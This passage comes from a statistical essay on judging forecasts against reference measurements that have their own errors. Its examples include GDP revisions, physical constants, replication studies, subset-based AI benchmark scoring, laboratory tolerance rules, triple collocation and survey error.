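The early figure therefore varies less than the truth. If the office also knew everything the forecaster knew, the difference between the forecast and the early figure has variance σ² − ω², as when a forecast's sample is part of the reference. If the early figure instead equals the truth plus noise, the variance is σ² + ω². The table assumes forecast errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and revisions with a standard deviation of 1 point.

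| | Noise | News |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of early figure minus forecast | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| Coverage of a correct 95% interval | 92.0% | 97.6% |
| Change in the expected log score | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Coverage after the scorer perturbs the forecast | 95.0% | 98.9% |

Perturbing the forecast correctly adjusts for noise, but it makes the problem worse under news. If a forecaster instead narrowed the intervals until 95% of them contained the early figure, only 91% would contain true growth.

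Past revisions show whether the noise model or the news model fits better. Under the noise model, high early figures tend to be revised down and low ones up, and the revised series varies less than the early one. Under the news model, revisions are unrelated to the early figures, and the revised series varies more than the early one. Real revisions probably contain some noise and some news.

### US growth forecasts and six measures of GDP

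Hoga and Dimitriadis tested whether a better measure of GDP makes it easier to tell a good forecast from a worse one. They used six measures of US growth from 1985 to the third quarter of 2019. Four add up spending: the first, second and third releases, and the figures available in September 2020. The fifth adds up incomes, which should give the same total but doesn't quite. The sixth, GDP Plus, combines spending and income figures in a model where each equals true growth plus its own error. The measures sometimes differ widely. For the first quarter of 2008, the three early releases show growth, while the 2020 figures show a decline of almost 2.5%.

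They needed pairs of forecasts in which the better one was known, so they compared forecasts of the same quarter made one, two and four quarters ahead. The more recent forecast can use more information and should be better. Some forecasts came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which polls private-sector economists, and the others came from the Greenbook, which Federal Reserve staff prepare for the bank's policy meetings. Three pairs of horizons, two sources and two versions of the test gave 12 tests for each measure of GDP.

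The more recent forecasts had the smaller squared error in every comparison. The 2020 spending figures gave a lower p-value than the first release in all 12 tests, and they gave the lowest p-value of the four releases in nine. The p-value is the chance of seeing an error gap at least this large if the forecasts were equally good. Hoga and Dimitriadis conclude that more precise measurements make differences between forecasts easier to detect.

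The evidence is weaker than it looks from those counts, because no p-value was below 0.05 and the 12 tests use overlapping data. The third release is presumably better than the first, but it gave a higher p-value in eight of the 12 tests. Among the three latest measures, GDP Plus gave the lowest p-value in five of the six tests on the survey forecasts but in none of those on the Greenbook forecasts.

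The theory also makes a more specific prediction. If every measure is unbiased, a more precise one should leave the expected gap in squared error unchanged and reduce its standard error. The published gaps and p-values are enough to work out the standard errors for the simpler version of the test:

| Forecasts compared | Gap, first release | Standard error | Gap, 2020 figures | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
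| Greenbook, 1 and 2 quarters ahead | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Greenbook, 1 and 4 quarters ahead | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Greenbook, 2 and 4 quarters ahead | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Survey, 1 and 2 quarters ahead | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Survey, 1 and 4 quarters ahead | 1.15 | 0.72 | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| Survey, 2 and 4 quarters ahead | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

In four of the six rows, the standard error is larger with the 2020 figures, and the p-value is lower only because the gap is larger. The larger gaps may be due to chance. The news model predicts the larger standard errors, because under it revised figures vary more than early ones. Under pure news, squared error would separate forecasts better when measured against the first release than against true growth. Hoga and Dimitriadis consider that unrealistic for GDP and assume noise, but their results don't clearly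 support either model.

Hoga and Dimitriadis also checked whether earlier information could predict the differences between the measures, which would mean that some were biased. Only two of 75 tests rejected unbiasedness at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. All five p-values below 0.10 involved the first release. The check can't distinguish noise from news, because the error can't be predicted in advance in either case. It would also miss a bias common to all six measures. They think such a bias is unlikely because the measures use different approaches, although five of the six rely at least partly on spending data.

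### Which release a central bank should use

Some central banks publish density forecasts, which give a whole distribution for future growth. The GDP release used to score one should depend on what the bank is predicting. If it is predicting the statistics office's next announcement, the first release is the true value and has no error. If it is predicting actual growth in the economy, a figure published some years later is the better reference, but the bank then has to wait that long for each score, and the office may have changed the definition of GDP in the meantime.

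Scoring every past forecast against today's figures mixes references of different quality. In the September 2020 data, the figure for early 1985 had gone through 35 years of revisions, and the figure for mid-2019 had gone through about one year. Scoring each forecast against the figure published a fixed time after the quarter, such as three years, avoids this.

Scoring forecasts against both an early and a late release takes little extra work and can explain odd results. Suppose a bank's 95% intervals contain 98% of first releases but 95% of the figures published three years later. The intervals look too wide when scored against first releases alone, but the bank should not narrow them if it is forecasting the economy itself rather than the first release.

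### Variances of share returns

Realized variance, the reference used in the earlier discussion of volatility, is the sum of squared returns over short intervals within a day. Kleen applies scoring rules to forecasts of realized variance for the large US companies in the S&P 100 index, and runs simulations modelled on GDP revisions and on market volatility.

A single wrong price can dominate a day's realized variance, so Kleen's result that gross errors disturb rankings by the CRPS less than rankings by the log score is particularly relevant here. Suppose a share typically moves by 1.5% a day, so its daily variance is 0.000225. If one five-minute price is 5% too high, it creates a false rise and then a false fall, which together add 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the realized variance, about 22 times the correct value.

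Kleen also shows that all the usual scores for distributions are robust to rescaling the data, so the choice between percentages and fractions does not decide the comparison. Measurement error can affect the comparison because it changes some readings much more than others.

### Old measurements of physical constants

Physicists publish a standard deviation with each measurement, which amounts to a forecast of where the true value lies. Years later, a more precise measurement provides a check. Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986, reprinted in 2002) gives the example of Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge. Fifteen years later, it turned out to be wrong by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because Millikan had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air.

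Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that Henrion and Fischhoff found a "surprise index" ranging from about 10% to 40% across many physical measurements. The index is the share of new values more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations from the old value. It should be about 2% if the old uncertainties are right and the new values are exact.

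The new values have errors too, but these would have to be very large to explain the surprises:

| Error ratio r | Expected share beyond 2.3 old standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2.5 | 39% |

Reference error could account for even the low end of the range only if the new measurements were no more precise than the old ones. They are usually much more precise. Mohr and Taylor report that most standard deviations in the 1998 set of constants recommended by CODATA, an international committee on scientific data, were between a twelfth and a fifth of those in the 1986 set, so r was between about 0.08 and 0.2. At these ratios, the reference error adds at most 0.3 percentage points to the expected share.

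Error in the later reference value explains little of a large miss in an early estimate of the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism. The recommended value of the constant's inverse was 137.0388 in 1963, with a standard deviation of 0.0006, and 137.0360 in 1969, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. The change was 4.6 of the 1963 standard deviations, or 4.4 standard deviations after allowing for the error in both values. The 1963 compilers had left out the wrong data when they reconciled conflicting experiments.

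*Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (Shlyakhter, 1994) dealt with reference error by selecting which measurements to compare. The study covered successive measurements of particle masses and lifetimes, nuclear magnetic moments and neutron scattering. It kept only pairs in which the new standard deviation was at most a quarter of the old one, and dropped misses of more than ten standard deviations as probable blunders. Large misses were still far more common than they would be under a normal distribution.

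Shlyakhter fitted a model in which the real standard deviation exceeds the stated one by a factor that varies from case to case. With the parameter value that fits physical measurements, about 25% of new values lie more than two of the old stated standard deviations from the old values, compared with 4.6% for a normal distribution. If the new measurement's stated standard deviation is a quarter of the old one, its error would raise the normal share only to 5.2%. The new uncertainties may also have been understated, but even if the real errors in the new measurements were three times as large as stated, the share would be only 11%, so the old uncertainties must have been too small.

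Agreement among old measurements is poor evidence that they are right. Henrion and Fischhoff describe six pre-1973 measurements of a parameter for a small asymmetry in particle physics. The six agreed reasonably well, but their average was about seven standard deviations from later, more accurate measurements. Using one of the six as the reference for the other five would not have revealed the error, because all six apparently shared it.

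In Shlyakhter's history of neutron lifetime measurements, the errors shrank over the years, but the stated standard deviations shrank too. The errors stayed as large as before relative to the stated uncertainty, and many exceeded two standard deviations.

The same study found even larger relative errors in forecasts about society. The United Nations' 1972 population projections for 1985 gave high, medium and low figures, and Shlyakhter treated the range from low to high as a 68% interval. In the fitted model, almost half of the outcomes are more than two standard deviations from the projection. For census error to explain this, the 1985 figures would have to be nearly three times as uncertain as the projections made 13 years earlier. The 68% figure is a guess, but a higher probability would make the projections look even more overconfident.

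The reference values may have been seriously wrong for some countries. Shlyakhter excluded 31 of the 164 countries because their errors were extreme, and the causes included unexpected migration and politically biased reporting. Migration makes the forecast itself wrong, but biased reporting can make a good forecast look wrong, and the size of the error cannot be used to tell which happened.

US government energy forecasts for 1990 showed a similar pattern to the neutron measurements. The 1987 forecasts were somewhat more accurate than the 1983 forecasts, but their ranges were also narrower, so misses that were large relative to the range were about as common.

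### Replications of experiments

When researchers repeat an experiment, the new result is often not much more precise than the old one, so its error matters more than in physics. As in Cumming's calculation, the original study supplies the forecast and the replication is the reference. If the two estimates have standard errors s₁ and s₂, the 95% prediction interval for the replication is

original estimate ± 1.96 √(s₁² + s₂²).

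*A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* describes the same method in words. The method starts from the original effect and its variation, then adds the variation expected from a replication of the planned size. This is the same as perturbing the forecast.

Suppose an original study finds that a training course raises test scores by 6 points, with a standard error of 2.5, and the replication has a standard error of 1.5. The usual confidence interval for the population effect runs from 1.1 to 10.9 points, and the prediction interval for the replication runs from 0.3 to 11.7. A replication estimate of 0.8 points is outside the confidence interval but inside the prediction interval, so it is consistent with the original study.

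Patil, Peng and Leek (2016), in *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?*, applied prediction intervals to a large project that had repeated published psychology experiments. News reports had said that only 36% of the results replicated, counting a replication as successful if it was statistically significant. Patil and colleagues found that 77% of the replication effects lay inside the 95% prediction intervals.

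The two figures measure different things. A replication can fail to reach significance and still agree with the original if either study is small. But if sampling error were the only problem, about 95% of the effects would have fallen inside the intervals, so 77% is still a poor result. The post *A glass half full interpretation of the replicability of psychological science* (2015), on the blog Simply Statistics, mentions publication bias, regression to the mean and flexible data analysis as complications. It also points out that many of the studies were very small. The replications were generally larger but often still small.

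Even false findings often pass the test when studies are small. Suppose the true effect is zero and a journal published the original study only because its result was significant at the 5% level by chance.

| Size of the replication | Share inside the 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|
| Same as the original | 66% |
| Four times the original | 42% |
| So large that its error is negligible | 0% |

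If the replication is no larger than the original, two thirds of such false findings appear to replicate. The prediction interval correctly allows for the replication's error, but that makes it wide enough to include many results near zero. So a share of 77% does not mean that 77% of the original findings were true.

*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* also cautions that the more uncertain an original finding is, the harder it is for a replication to contradict it. In that project, 56 of 97 effects that were positive in the original experiments (58%) met the prediction-interval criterion. *Eleven years of student replication projects* reports 61 of 136 (45%) in psychology. These percentages are hard to compare directly because the criterion is stricter for larger studies.

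In the student projects, the overall judgement of how well each study replicated had a correlation of only 0.36 with whether the result lay inside the interval. If the original effect was large and precise and the new one is smaller but clear, the replication can fail the interval test and still seem successful to most readers. A replication of an imprecise original can pass even if the new effect is close to zero.

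Researchers also disagree about how much to expect from a replication. *Realistic Expectations for Replications* argues that Spence and Stanley's early work on the subject was far too pessimistic, but it describes the prediction intervals they later promoted as well established. Allowing for sampling error is uncontroversial, but it is harder to decide how many of the remaining misses come from bias in the original studies and how many from real differences between the experiments.

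### AI benchmarks scored on a subset of questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for measuring what AI models can do. Running every model on every question is expensive, so some evaluators run only a subset and give an interval for the score on the full set. They can check the interval by running the remaining questions.

In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) compared estimates with more precise measurements on a large scale. They collected recorded answers from about 4,400 language models to two sets of questions, one of 12,032 and one of 9,574. They used the older half of the models to learn which questions are informative, then estimated the newer half's scores using 2.5% to 25% of the questions. They repeated the estimation 100 times for each model.

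Their method predicts a new model's chance of answering each question and corrects the predictions as answers arrive. It asks uncertain questions more often than easy ones, which would bias a simple average. For each question it asks, it therefore calculates

average prediction over the full set + (answer − prediction)/(N × q),

where the answer counts as 1 if correct and 0 if not, N is the number of questions, and q was the chance of choosing this one. Dividing by q gives rarely chosen questions more weight. The estimated score is the average of these values, and it is unbiased even if the predictions are poor.

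The 95% intervals contained the full-set score about 95% of the time, though coverage fell short by less than one percentage point with the smallest subsets. Wu and colleagues also divided the models into four groups by how well the method predicted their answers. Poor predictions widened the intervals, but coverage with 7.5% of the questions stayed between 94.64% and 94.84% in all four groups. At best, the method needed a fifth as many questions as uniform sampling for an interval of the same width.

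The overlap between the subset and the full set does not raise coverage here, because the method draws questions with replacement, so the same one can come up twice, and its standard error already measures the distance to the full-set score. An evaluator who asked a quarter of the questions without repeats and used the ordinary standard error would get 97.6% coverage, as in the nested-survey example. When Wu and colleagues excluded questions the method had already asked but kept its formulas unchanged, coverage fell well below 95% for larger subsets because the weights no longer matched the chances of selection.

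If the true value is defined as the score on those recorded answers, the reference has no error. But a model can answer the same question differently on another run, and Wu and colleagues cite evidence that this happens even with settings meant to remove randomness. Their check could not detect this variation because the subset and the full set used the same recorded answers. To include it, an evaluator would have to run the model again for the full-set score.

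*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a method that divides a fixed number of runs among tasks and uses disagreements between repeated runs to set the width of the interval. In a test on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each method received 1,100 outputs per model configuration. The proposed method gave narrower intervals than uniform allocation in 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

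Watching the interval as answers come in and stopping once it is narrow enough creates another problem. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, and someone who checks it repeatedly has more chances to stop on one that misses the full-set score. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) constructs a sequence of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the full-set score, so the evaluator can stop at any point.

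Users may care less about a benchmark's particular questions than about all the similar questions someone could ask. In that case, the score on the full benchmark is itself an estimate from a sample. *CELEUS* (2026) distinguishes the two targets and uses a wider interval for the larger population of questions, assuming that the benchmark's questions are independent random draws from it. Wu and colleagues avoid that assumption because benchmarks often include deliberately difficult or unusual questions and may not represent what users ask.

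Whether an interval is meant to cover the full-set score or accuracy on a wider population matters most for the most efficient methods. With 1,500 of the 12,032 questions, Wu and colleagues obtained intervals as narrow as uniform sampling would give with 7,515. If the benchmark were a random sample from a wider population, the full-set score would have its own sampling error. The ratio of its variance to the estimate's variance, r², would be about 7,515/12,032, or 0.62. An interval that contains the full-set score 95% of the time would then contain the model's accuracy on the wider population only about 88% of the time.

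## When a reference can stand in for the truth

A scorer can treat a reference as the truth if ignoring its error would not change the conclusion. The reference error has to be small compared with the forecast error, average zero, and be unrelated to the forecast. The record has to be short enough for chance variation to outweigh the remaining bias, and the reference has to measure the quantity that the forecaster predicted. In the survey example, sampling error alone does little harm in a record of a few hundred forecasts, but real surveys also have other errors, which can be several times larger.

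As before, calculations without a named source are original and assume normal distributions.

### Laboratory rules for a small enough error

According to a forecast verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, scorers can ignore observation errors that are "much smaller than the expected error in the forecast". Measurement laboratories have quantified "much smaller".

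One rule comes from proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares each result with an assigned value. The score is the difference divided by a permitted standard deviation, and a score above 3 or below −3 is unacceptable. ISO's standard 13528 on *proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison* (2015) lets the organiser neglect the assigned value's uncertainty if it is below 0.3 of the permitted standard deviation. At that limit, r = 0.3 for a laboratory whose errors have exactly the permitted spread, and error in the assigned value raises the share of unacceptable scores from 0.27% to 0.41%.

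Under a similar rule in the 2006 protocol from IUPAC, the international union of chemists, the assigned value's variance should be at most a tenth of the permitted variance, so r can be up to 0.32. The exact factor is described in the protocol as "essentially arbitrary". If the variance exceeds that limit, organisers should label the scores, for example as provisional. They should also set a ceiling, normally no higher than half the permitted variance, and issue no scores when the assigned value's variance exceeds it.

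Calibration laboratories use a 4:1 ratio of tolerance to uncertainty. NASA's *Estimation and Evaluation of Measurement Decision Risk* (2010) gives the definition from the American standard Z540.3, which requires that for an instrument with tolerance ±L, L be at least four times the expanded uncertainty of the measurement that checks it. Expanded uncertainty is two standard deviations, or 2ω, so L must be at least 8ω. The resulting r depends on how L compares with the instruments' actual errors.

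| Rule | Largest r | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4:1, if 95% of instruments are within tolerance | 0.25 | 94.3% |
| ISO 13528 | 0.30 | 94.0% |
| IUPAC, scores without a warning | 0.32 | 93.8% |
| 4:1, if the tolerance is three standard deviations | 0.38 | 93.4% |
| IUPAC, highest normal ceiling for issuing scores | 0.71 | 89.0% |

The meaning of 4:1 has also changed. Song (1997), in *The Guidelines for Expressing Measurement Uncertainties and the 4:1 Test Uncertainty Ratio*, describes how American laboratories began to combine error components by root sum of squares instead of simple addition, and to quote two standard deviations instead of three. Together these changes often halved the calculated uncertainty, so a laboratory with a ratio of 2:1 could reach 4:1 without improving its measurements.

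NASA calls the ratio "a crude risk control tool" that dates from a time when computing the risk of a wrong decision was impractical. For example, if every instrument of a given model is within tolerance, nobody can wrongly accept a bad one, whatever the ratio. Its handbook recommends calculating the risk directly. People who score forecasts can do the same, since the coverage formula needs only r.

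The laboratory rules are still useful as a first check. Their main limitation for forecasts is that they are meant for judging single results. A scorer who averages thousands of forecasts could notice that scores are 5% too spread out, which nobody could notice from one result.

### How many forecasts before the error shows

For a 95% interval, independent reference error lowers measured coverage by about 0.115r². The standard error of coverage measured from n independent forecasts is

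√(0.95 × 0.05/n) = 0.218/√n.

The bias equals one standard error when √n × r² = 1.90, or

n r⁴ ≈ 3.6.

The same calculation gives about 7.1 for a 99% interval. It gives exactly 2 for a calibrated forecaster's average log score, where the bias is r²/2 and the standard error is 0.71/√n.

| r | 95% interval | 99% interval | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36,000 | 71,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.2 | 2,260 | 4,500 | 1,250 |
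| 0.3 | 450 | 880 | 250 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 114 | 32 |

Halving r allows 16 times as many forecasts. A reference that just meets ISO's limit of 0.3 is good enough for a record of 100 forecasts but not 1,000.

Ignoring the reference's error matters more with more data, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same. Suppose a scorer uses a 5% significance test to check whether a calibrated forecaster's 95% intervals have 95% coverage, with a reference that has r = 0.2. The reference's error makes the forecaster look overconfident, so the test wrongly rejects the forecaster about 11% of the time with 1,000 forecasts, 18% with 2,260, and 56% with 10,000.

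A bias of one standard error is already large. Keeping it below a third of a standard error requires n r⁴ to be under 0.4, which allows 250 forecasts at r = 0.2 and 50 at r = 0.3. In these rules, n counts independent forecasts. The errors of forecasts for consecutive days tend to be correlated, so 1,000 such forecasts may carry no more information than a few hundred independent ones.

Comparing two forecasters requires a different check, because most of the bias cancels. On the log score, independent reference error shifts the difference between forecasters who state spreads s₁ and s₂ by

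(ω²/2) × |1/s₁² − 1/s₂²|.

With ω = 0.5 and stated spreads of 2.5 and 3 points, the shift is 0.006. If the leader is ahead by 0.05 on average, independent survey error cannot explain the lead, but chance still might.

### Errors shared with the forecast

Even when r is small, measured coverage can be noticeably wrong if the forecast and the reference share errors, because the effect of shared errors is proportional to r instead of r². Suppose the polling firm raises its sample to 38,400 people, so that r = 0.1. With independent errors, coverage would be 94.9%. If the forecaster relies on the firm's earlier polls and the correlation is −0.5, as in the earlier example, coverage is 96.0%. Measured coverage is then off by one percentage point, about twice the error that an independent survey of 10,000 people would cause.

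The scorer should first check whether the forecaster used earlier figures from the same source as the reference, and whether the people who compiled the reference used the forecast or data behind it. IUPAC describes an especially direct kind of sharing in proficiency tests, where the assigned value is most often the participants' own consensus. A bias that all the laboratories share can then go unnoticed for some time, though IUPAC considers this rare except in small groups that use the same method. If most of the laboratories are biased but a few are not, the unbiased ones can receive extreme scores.

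A second reference makes a numerical check possible. Let Y₂ be another firm's survey, with errors unrelated to those of Y and of the forecast. Then

covariance of (Y − μ) and (Y − Y₂) = ω² + c,

where c is the covariance of the forecast error and the reference error. With ω = 0.5, the result should be about 0.25 if the forecast and Y are independent. With r = 0.2 and a correlation of −0.5, it would be −0.375. The scorer needs a separate value for ω² to use this check, although a clearly negative result is a warning in any case.

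In weather forecasting, sharing is often unavoidable. *Verification against perturbed analyses and observations* describes a case in which adding noise to the analysis can give a short-range forecast the same root-mean-square error against it as against the truth. This seems to work because, as in the news model of GDP revisions, the difference between an optimal analysis and the forecast has variance σ² − ω², and adding noise with variance ω² brings it back to σ². The result holds only if the analysis is optimal and the ensemble is large, with a spread equal to the error of its mean.

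### Bias and mismatched definitions

The formula for sampling error gives a survey's ω only if the firm reaches a random sample and everyone answers. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 American polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the election results. The polls' root-mean-square error was about 3.5 percentage points, twice what most stated margins implied. Their 95% intervals contained the result in 73% of polls for Senate races, 74% for governors' races and 88% for presidential races.

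Polls of the same race tended to miss in the same direction, by about 2 points on average. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest this is because firms have trouble reaching the same groups and use similar methods to guess who will vote. A survey of all adults doesn't have to guess who will vote, but it still has trouble reaching those groups. Weighting the answers to match the population also increases random error, by about 30% for some leading polls, and most firms leave this increase out of their stated margins of error.

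Doubling the stated error is not a safe general correction. *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains why with a formula from Xiao-Li Meng. For a sample of n people from a population of N, the real error is roughly the stated standard error multiplied by

|correlation between responding and opinion| × √(N − n).

In a random sample, the correlation is typically about 1/√N, so the factor is close to 1. In a sample of volunteers, the factor can be very large. Suppose a million volunteers answer in a country with 50 million adults, and the correlation is only 0.005. The stated standard error is 0.05 points, but the factor is 35, so the real error is 1.7 points, about as large as for a random sample of 820 people. For a forecaster with σ = 2.5, the stated standard error gives an r of 0.02, but the real error gives 0.69.

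A reference can also be precise and unbiased but measure the wrong quantity. Suppose the forecaster predicts that 40% of all adults will favour the lower voting age, and the firm publishes the share among those who have an opinion. If 8% of adults have no opinion, a true 40% becomes 43.5% in the published figure. The sampling error is still about half a point, but the forecaster's 95% intervals contain the published figure only about 70% of the time.

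The forecast and the reference should therefore match in place, time, averaging period and definition. Mittermaier and Stephenson studied how British stations' practice of taking readings ten minutes early affects temperature scores, and they list other mismatches too. A better anemometer would not fix the mismatch for wind, because the stations report an average over the ten minutes ending ten minutes before the hour, while the Met Office's model gives the value at a single moment closest to the hour.

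### Estimating the reference error without the truth

Repeating the measurement is the simplest way to estimate ω. If the polling firm runs the same survey twice on the same day with fresh samples, the difference between the results has variance 2ω². A standard deviation of 0.71 points across many such differences gives ω = 0.71/√2 = 0.5. This method misses any error that is the same both times, such as one caused by slanted wording or by a group of people who never answer.

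Measuring some of the occasions with a better instrument also reveals errors of that kind. The average difference between the reference and the better instrument estimates the reference's bias, and the scatter of the differences estimates ω. The estimate of ω is slightly too high if the better instrument has some error.

For surveys, official records can stand in for the truth. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) checked American surveys against government figures on 28 subjects. The average absolute error was 2.6 points for panels recruited by random sampling and 5.8 for samples of volunteers. The error also varied greatly by subject. All three randomly recruited panels had errors below 2 points for marital status and candidates' vote shares, but overestimated turnout by 8 or 9 points. The benchmark questions should therefore resemble the forecast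 questions as closely as possible, because an error measured on marital status could greatly understate the error on questions about politics.

### Triple collocation

With three independent measurements of the same quantity, a scorer can estimate the error of each without knowing which is best. Suppose firms A, B and C each survey opinion on the same questions. The difference between two firms' results does not contain the truth, so its variance is the sum of their two error variances. Three pairs give three equations, and *A new approach to the assessment of stochastic errors of radio source* (2013) gives the solution:

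ω_A² = (V_AB + V_AC − V_BC)/2,

where V_AB is the variance of the differences between A and B. If V_AB is 1.25, V_AC is 4.25 and V_BC is 5.00, then

- ω_A² = (1.25 + 4.25 − 5.00)/2 = 0.25, so ω_A = 0.5 points;
- ω_B² = (1.25 + 5.00 − 4.25)/2 = 1.00, so ω_B = 1 point;
- ω_C² = (4.25 + 5.00 − 1.25)/2 = 4.00, so ω_C = 2 points.

Ad Stoffelen developed a more general version in 1998 for winds measured by buoys, by satellite and by a weather model, and called it triple collocation. It allows the three systems to have different scales. In the version given by Vogelzang and Stoffelen (2012), in *Triple collocation*, the error variance of C is

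C_CC − C_AC × C_BC/C_AB,

where C_CC is the variance of C's results and the other terms are covariances between firms. Suppose the true shares vary between questions with a variance of 100, and firm C's results move by only 0.9 points for each point of real difference. Then C_AB is 100, C_AC and C_BC are both 90, and C_CC is 85. The formula gives 85 − 90 × 90/100 = 4, the correct value. The version based on differences would give 5, because it counts the scale mismatch as error.

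The method requires errors that are unrelated to one another and to the truth, and whose variance is the same for high and low values. The scorer must also choose one system to treat as unbiased, so the method cannot detect a bias in that system. Vogelzang and Stoffelen add that collecting enough matching measurements typically takes a year.

The forecast can be one of the three systems, and the method then estimates σ too. In that case, the version based on differences is safer, because a calibrated forecast's centre varies less than the truth and the covariance version treats this as a difference in scale. With the same variance of 100 between questions, the covariance version would estimate σ as 2.4 points instead of 2.5.

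The estimate of ω² can be imprecise when one system is much better than the others. With three surveys of 10,000 people on 200 questions, the estimate has a standard error of 0.04 around the true value of 0.25. If the scorer instead combines one such survey with the forecast and a survey of 1,000 people, the standard error is 0.29, and about one estimate in five is negative. Negative estimates can come from chance or from shared errors.

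Vandal, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields*, applied triple collocation to two satellite methods and weather balloons. For one water-vapour channel, with 305 matched measurements, their new method differed from the balloons by 5.6 metres per second. They estimated an error of 3.3 for the new method and 3.8 for the operational one. These figures imply that the balloons, used as the reference, had an error of about 4.5 and so were apparently less accurate than either satellite method. That error includes balloon drift and the difference between measuring wind at a point and over an area.

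However, the two satellite methods track the same clouds, so they share some error. Vandal and colleagues show that this makes the estimated error variance too low for both satellite methods and too high for the balloons by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of the two satellite methods unchanged. They left ERA5 out of the calculation because it uses both balloon and satellite winds.

When two surveys share an error, triple collocation can wrongly attribute it to the forecaster. Suppose two survey firms miss the same people, which gives both surveys a common error of 1.5 points on top of a sampling error of 0.5. Triple collocation with the forecast as the third system would still put each survey's error at 0.5, but it would raise the estimate of σ from 2.5 to 2.9. The three systems should therefore have different sources of error.

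### Which forecast error belongs in the ratio

The σ in r is the forecaster's actual error, which may differ from the stated spread. Using the stated spread makes r too small if the forecaster is underconfident and too large if the forecaster is overconfident. For example, if a forecaster states a spread of 2.5 points but has an actual error of only 1.25, using the stated spread with the larger survey gives r = 0.2 instead of 0.4.

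If the errors are independent, the scorer can instead use the standard deviation D of the differences between reference and forecast:

σ = √(D² − ω²).

Here D would be 1.35 points, which gives σ = 1.25 and the correct r. The log score is an exception because its bias is ω²/(2s²), where s is the stated spread.

### A worked decision

Suppose a scorer has 400 independent forecasts from the forecaster in the survey example, each with a stated spread of 2.5 points. The 95% intervals contain the survey result 374 times (93.5%), and D is 2.63 points. Can the scorer treat the surveys of 10,000 people as the truth?

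Counting only sampling error, ω is 0.5 and r is about 0.2. With 400 forecasts, the bias in coverage would be less than half a standard error, and it would take 2,260 forecasts for it to reach a full standard error. The surveys therefore seem good enough to stand in for the true values.

The scorer then looks for other errors. The firm's question has the same wording as the forecaster's, and its figures include people who answered "don't know". The forecaster used none of the firm's earlier polls. The surveys also contained 60 questions on similar subjects with answers in official records. On those questions, the firm's figures were on average 0.1 points too high, which could be due to chance, but its errors had a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

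With ω = 0.8, σ is √(2.63² − 0.8²) = 2.5 and r is 0.32, just over both ISO's limit and IUPAC's. n r⁴ is 4.2, above 3.6, so the bias in coverage of about 1.2 percentage points is larger than the standard error of 1.1. The scorer should not treat these surveys as the truth when checking coverage, although doing so would have been reasonable with 50 forecasts.

The surveys are still usable with a correction. Adding 1.2 points gives an estimated 94.7% coverage of the truth, which is no evidence of overconfidence. The 60 benchmark questions leave ω uncertain, between roughly 0.65 and 0.95, so the correction could be from 0.8 to 1.7 points.

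ISO allows organisers in this position to add the reference's variance to the permitted variance before calculating scores, much as a scorer does when perturbing a forecast. IUPAC advises against this because doing so would hide how uncertain the assigned value is. Publishing r and the uncorrected result beside the corrected one largely answers that objection for forecasts.

| What to report | In this example |
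|---|---|
| Quantity forecast | Share of all adults in favour on the survey date |
| Reference | Surveys of 10,000 people by a firm whose polls the forecaster did not use |
| Reference error | 0.8 points (0.65 to 0.95), from 60 benchmark questions |
| Bias found | 0.1 points, within chance |
| Error ratio | 0.32, with σ estimated from the differences |
| Coverage against the surveys | 93.5% of 400 forecasts |
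| Estimated coverage of the truth | 94.7% (94.3% to 95.2%, from the uncertainty in ω alone) |
| Log score, uncorrected and corrected | 2.39 and 2.34 |

If the forecaster had used the firm's earlier polls, the scorer could not rely on this correction. A correlation of −0.16 would cancel the effect of the survey's error on coverage, and a stronger one would reverse it. It would be better to score the forecasts against another firm's surveys, even if they were somewhat smaller.

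When two references are available and neither is clearly better, the scorer can report results against both, as Wessel and colleagues did for extreme heat. They said they thought the high-resolution analysis was probably closer to the truth because of its finer grid and its agreement with weather stations. They regarded their error-corrected scores as conservative estimates of performance.
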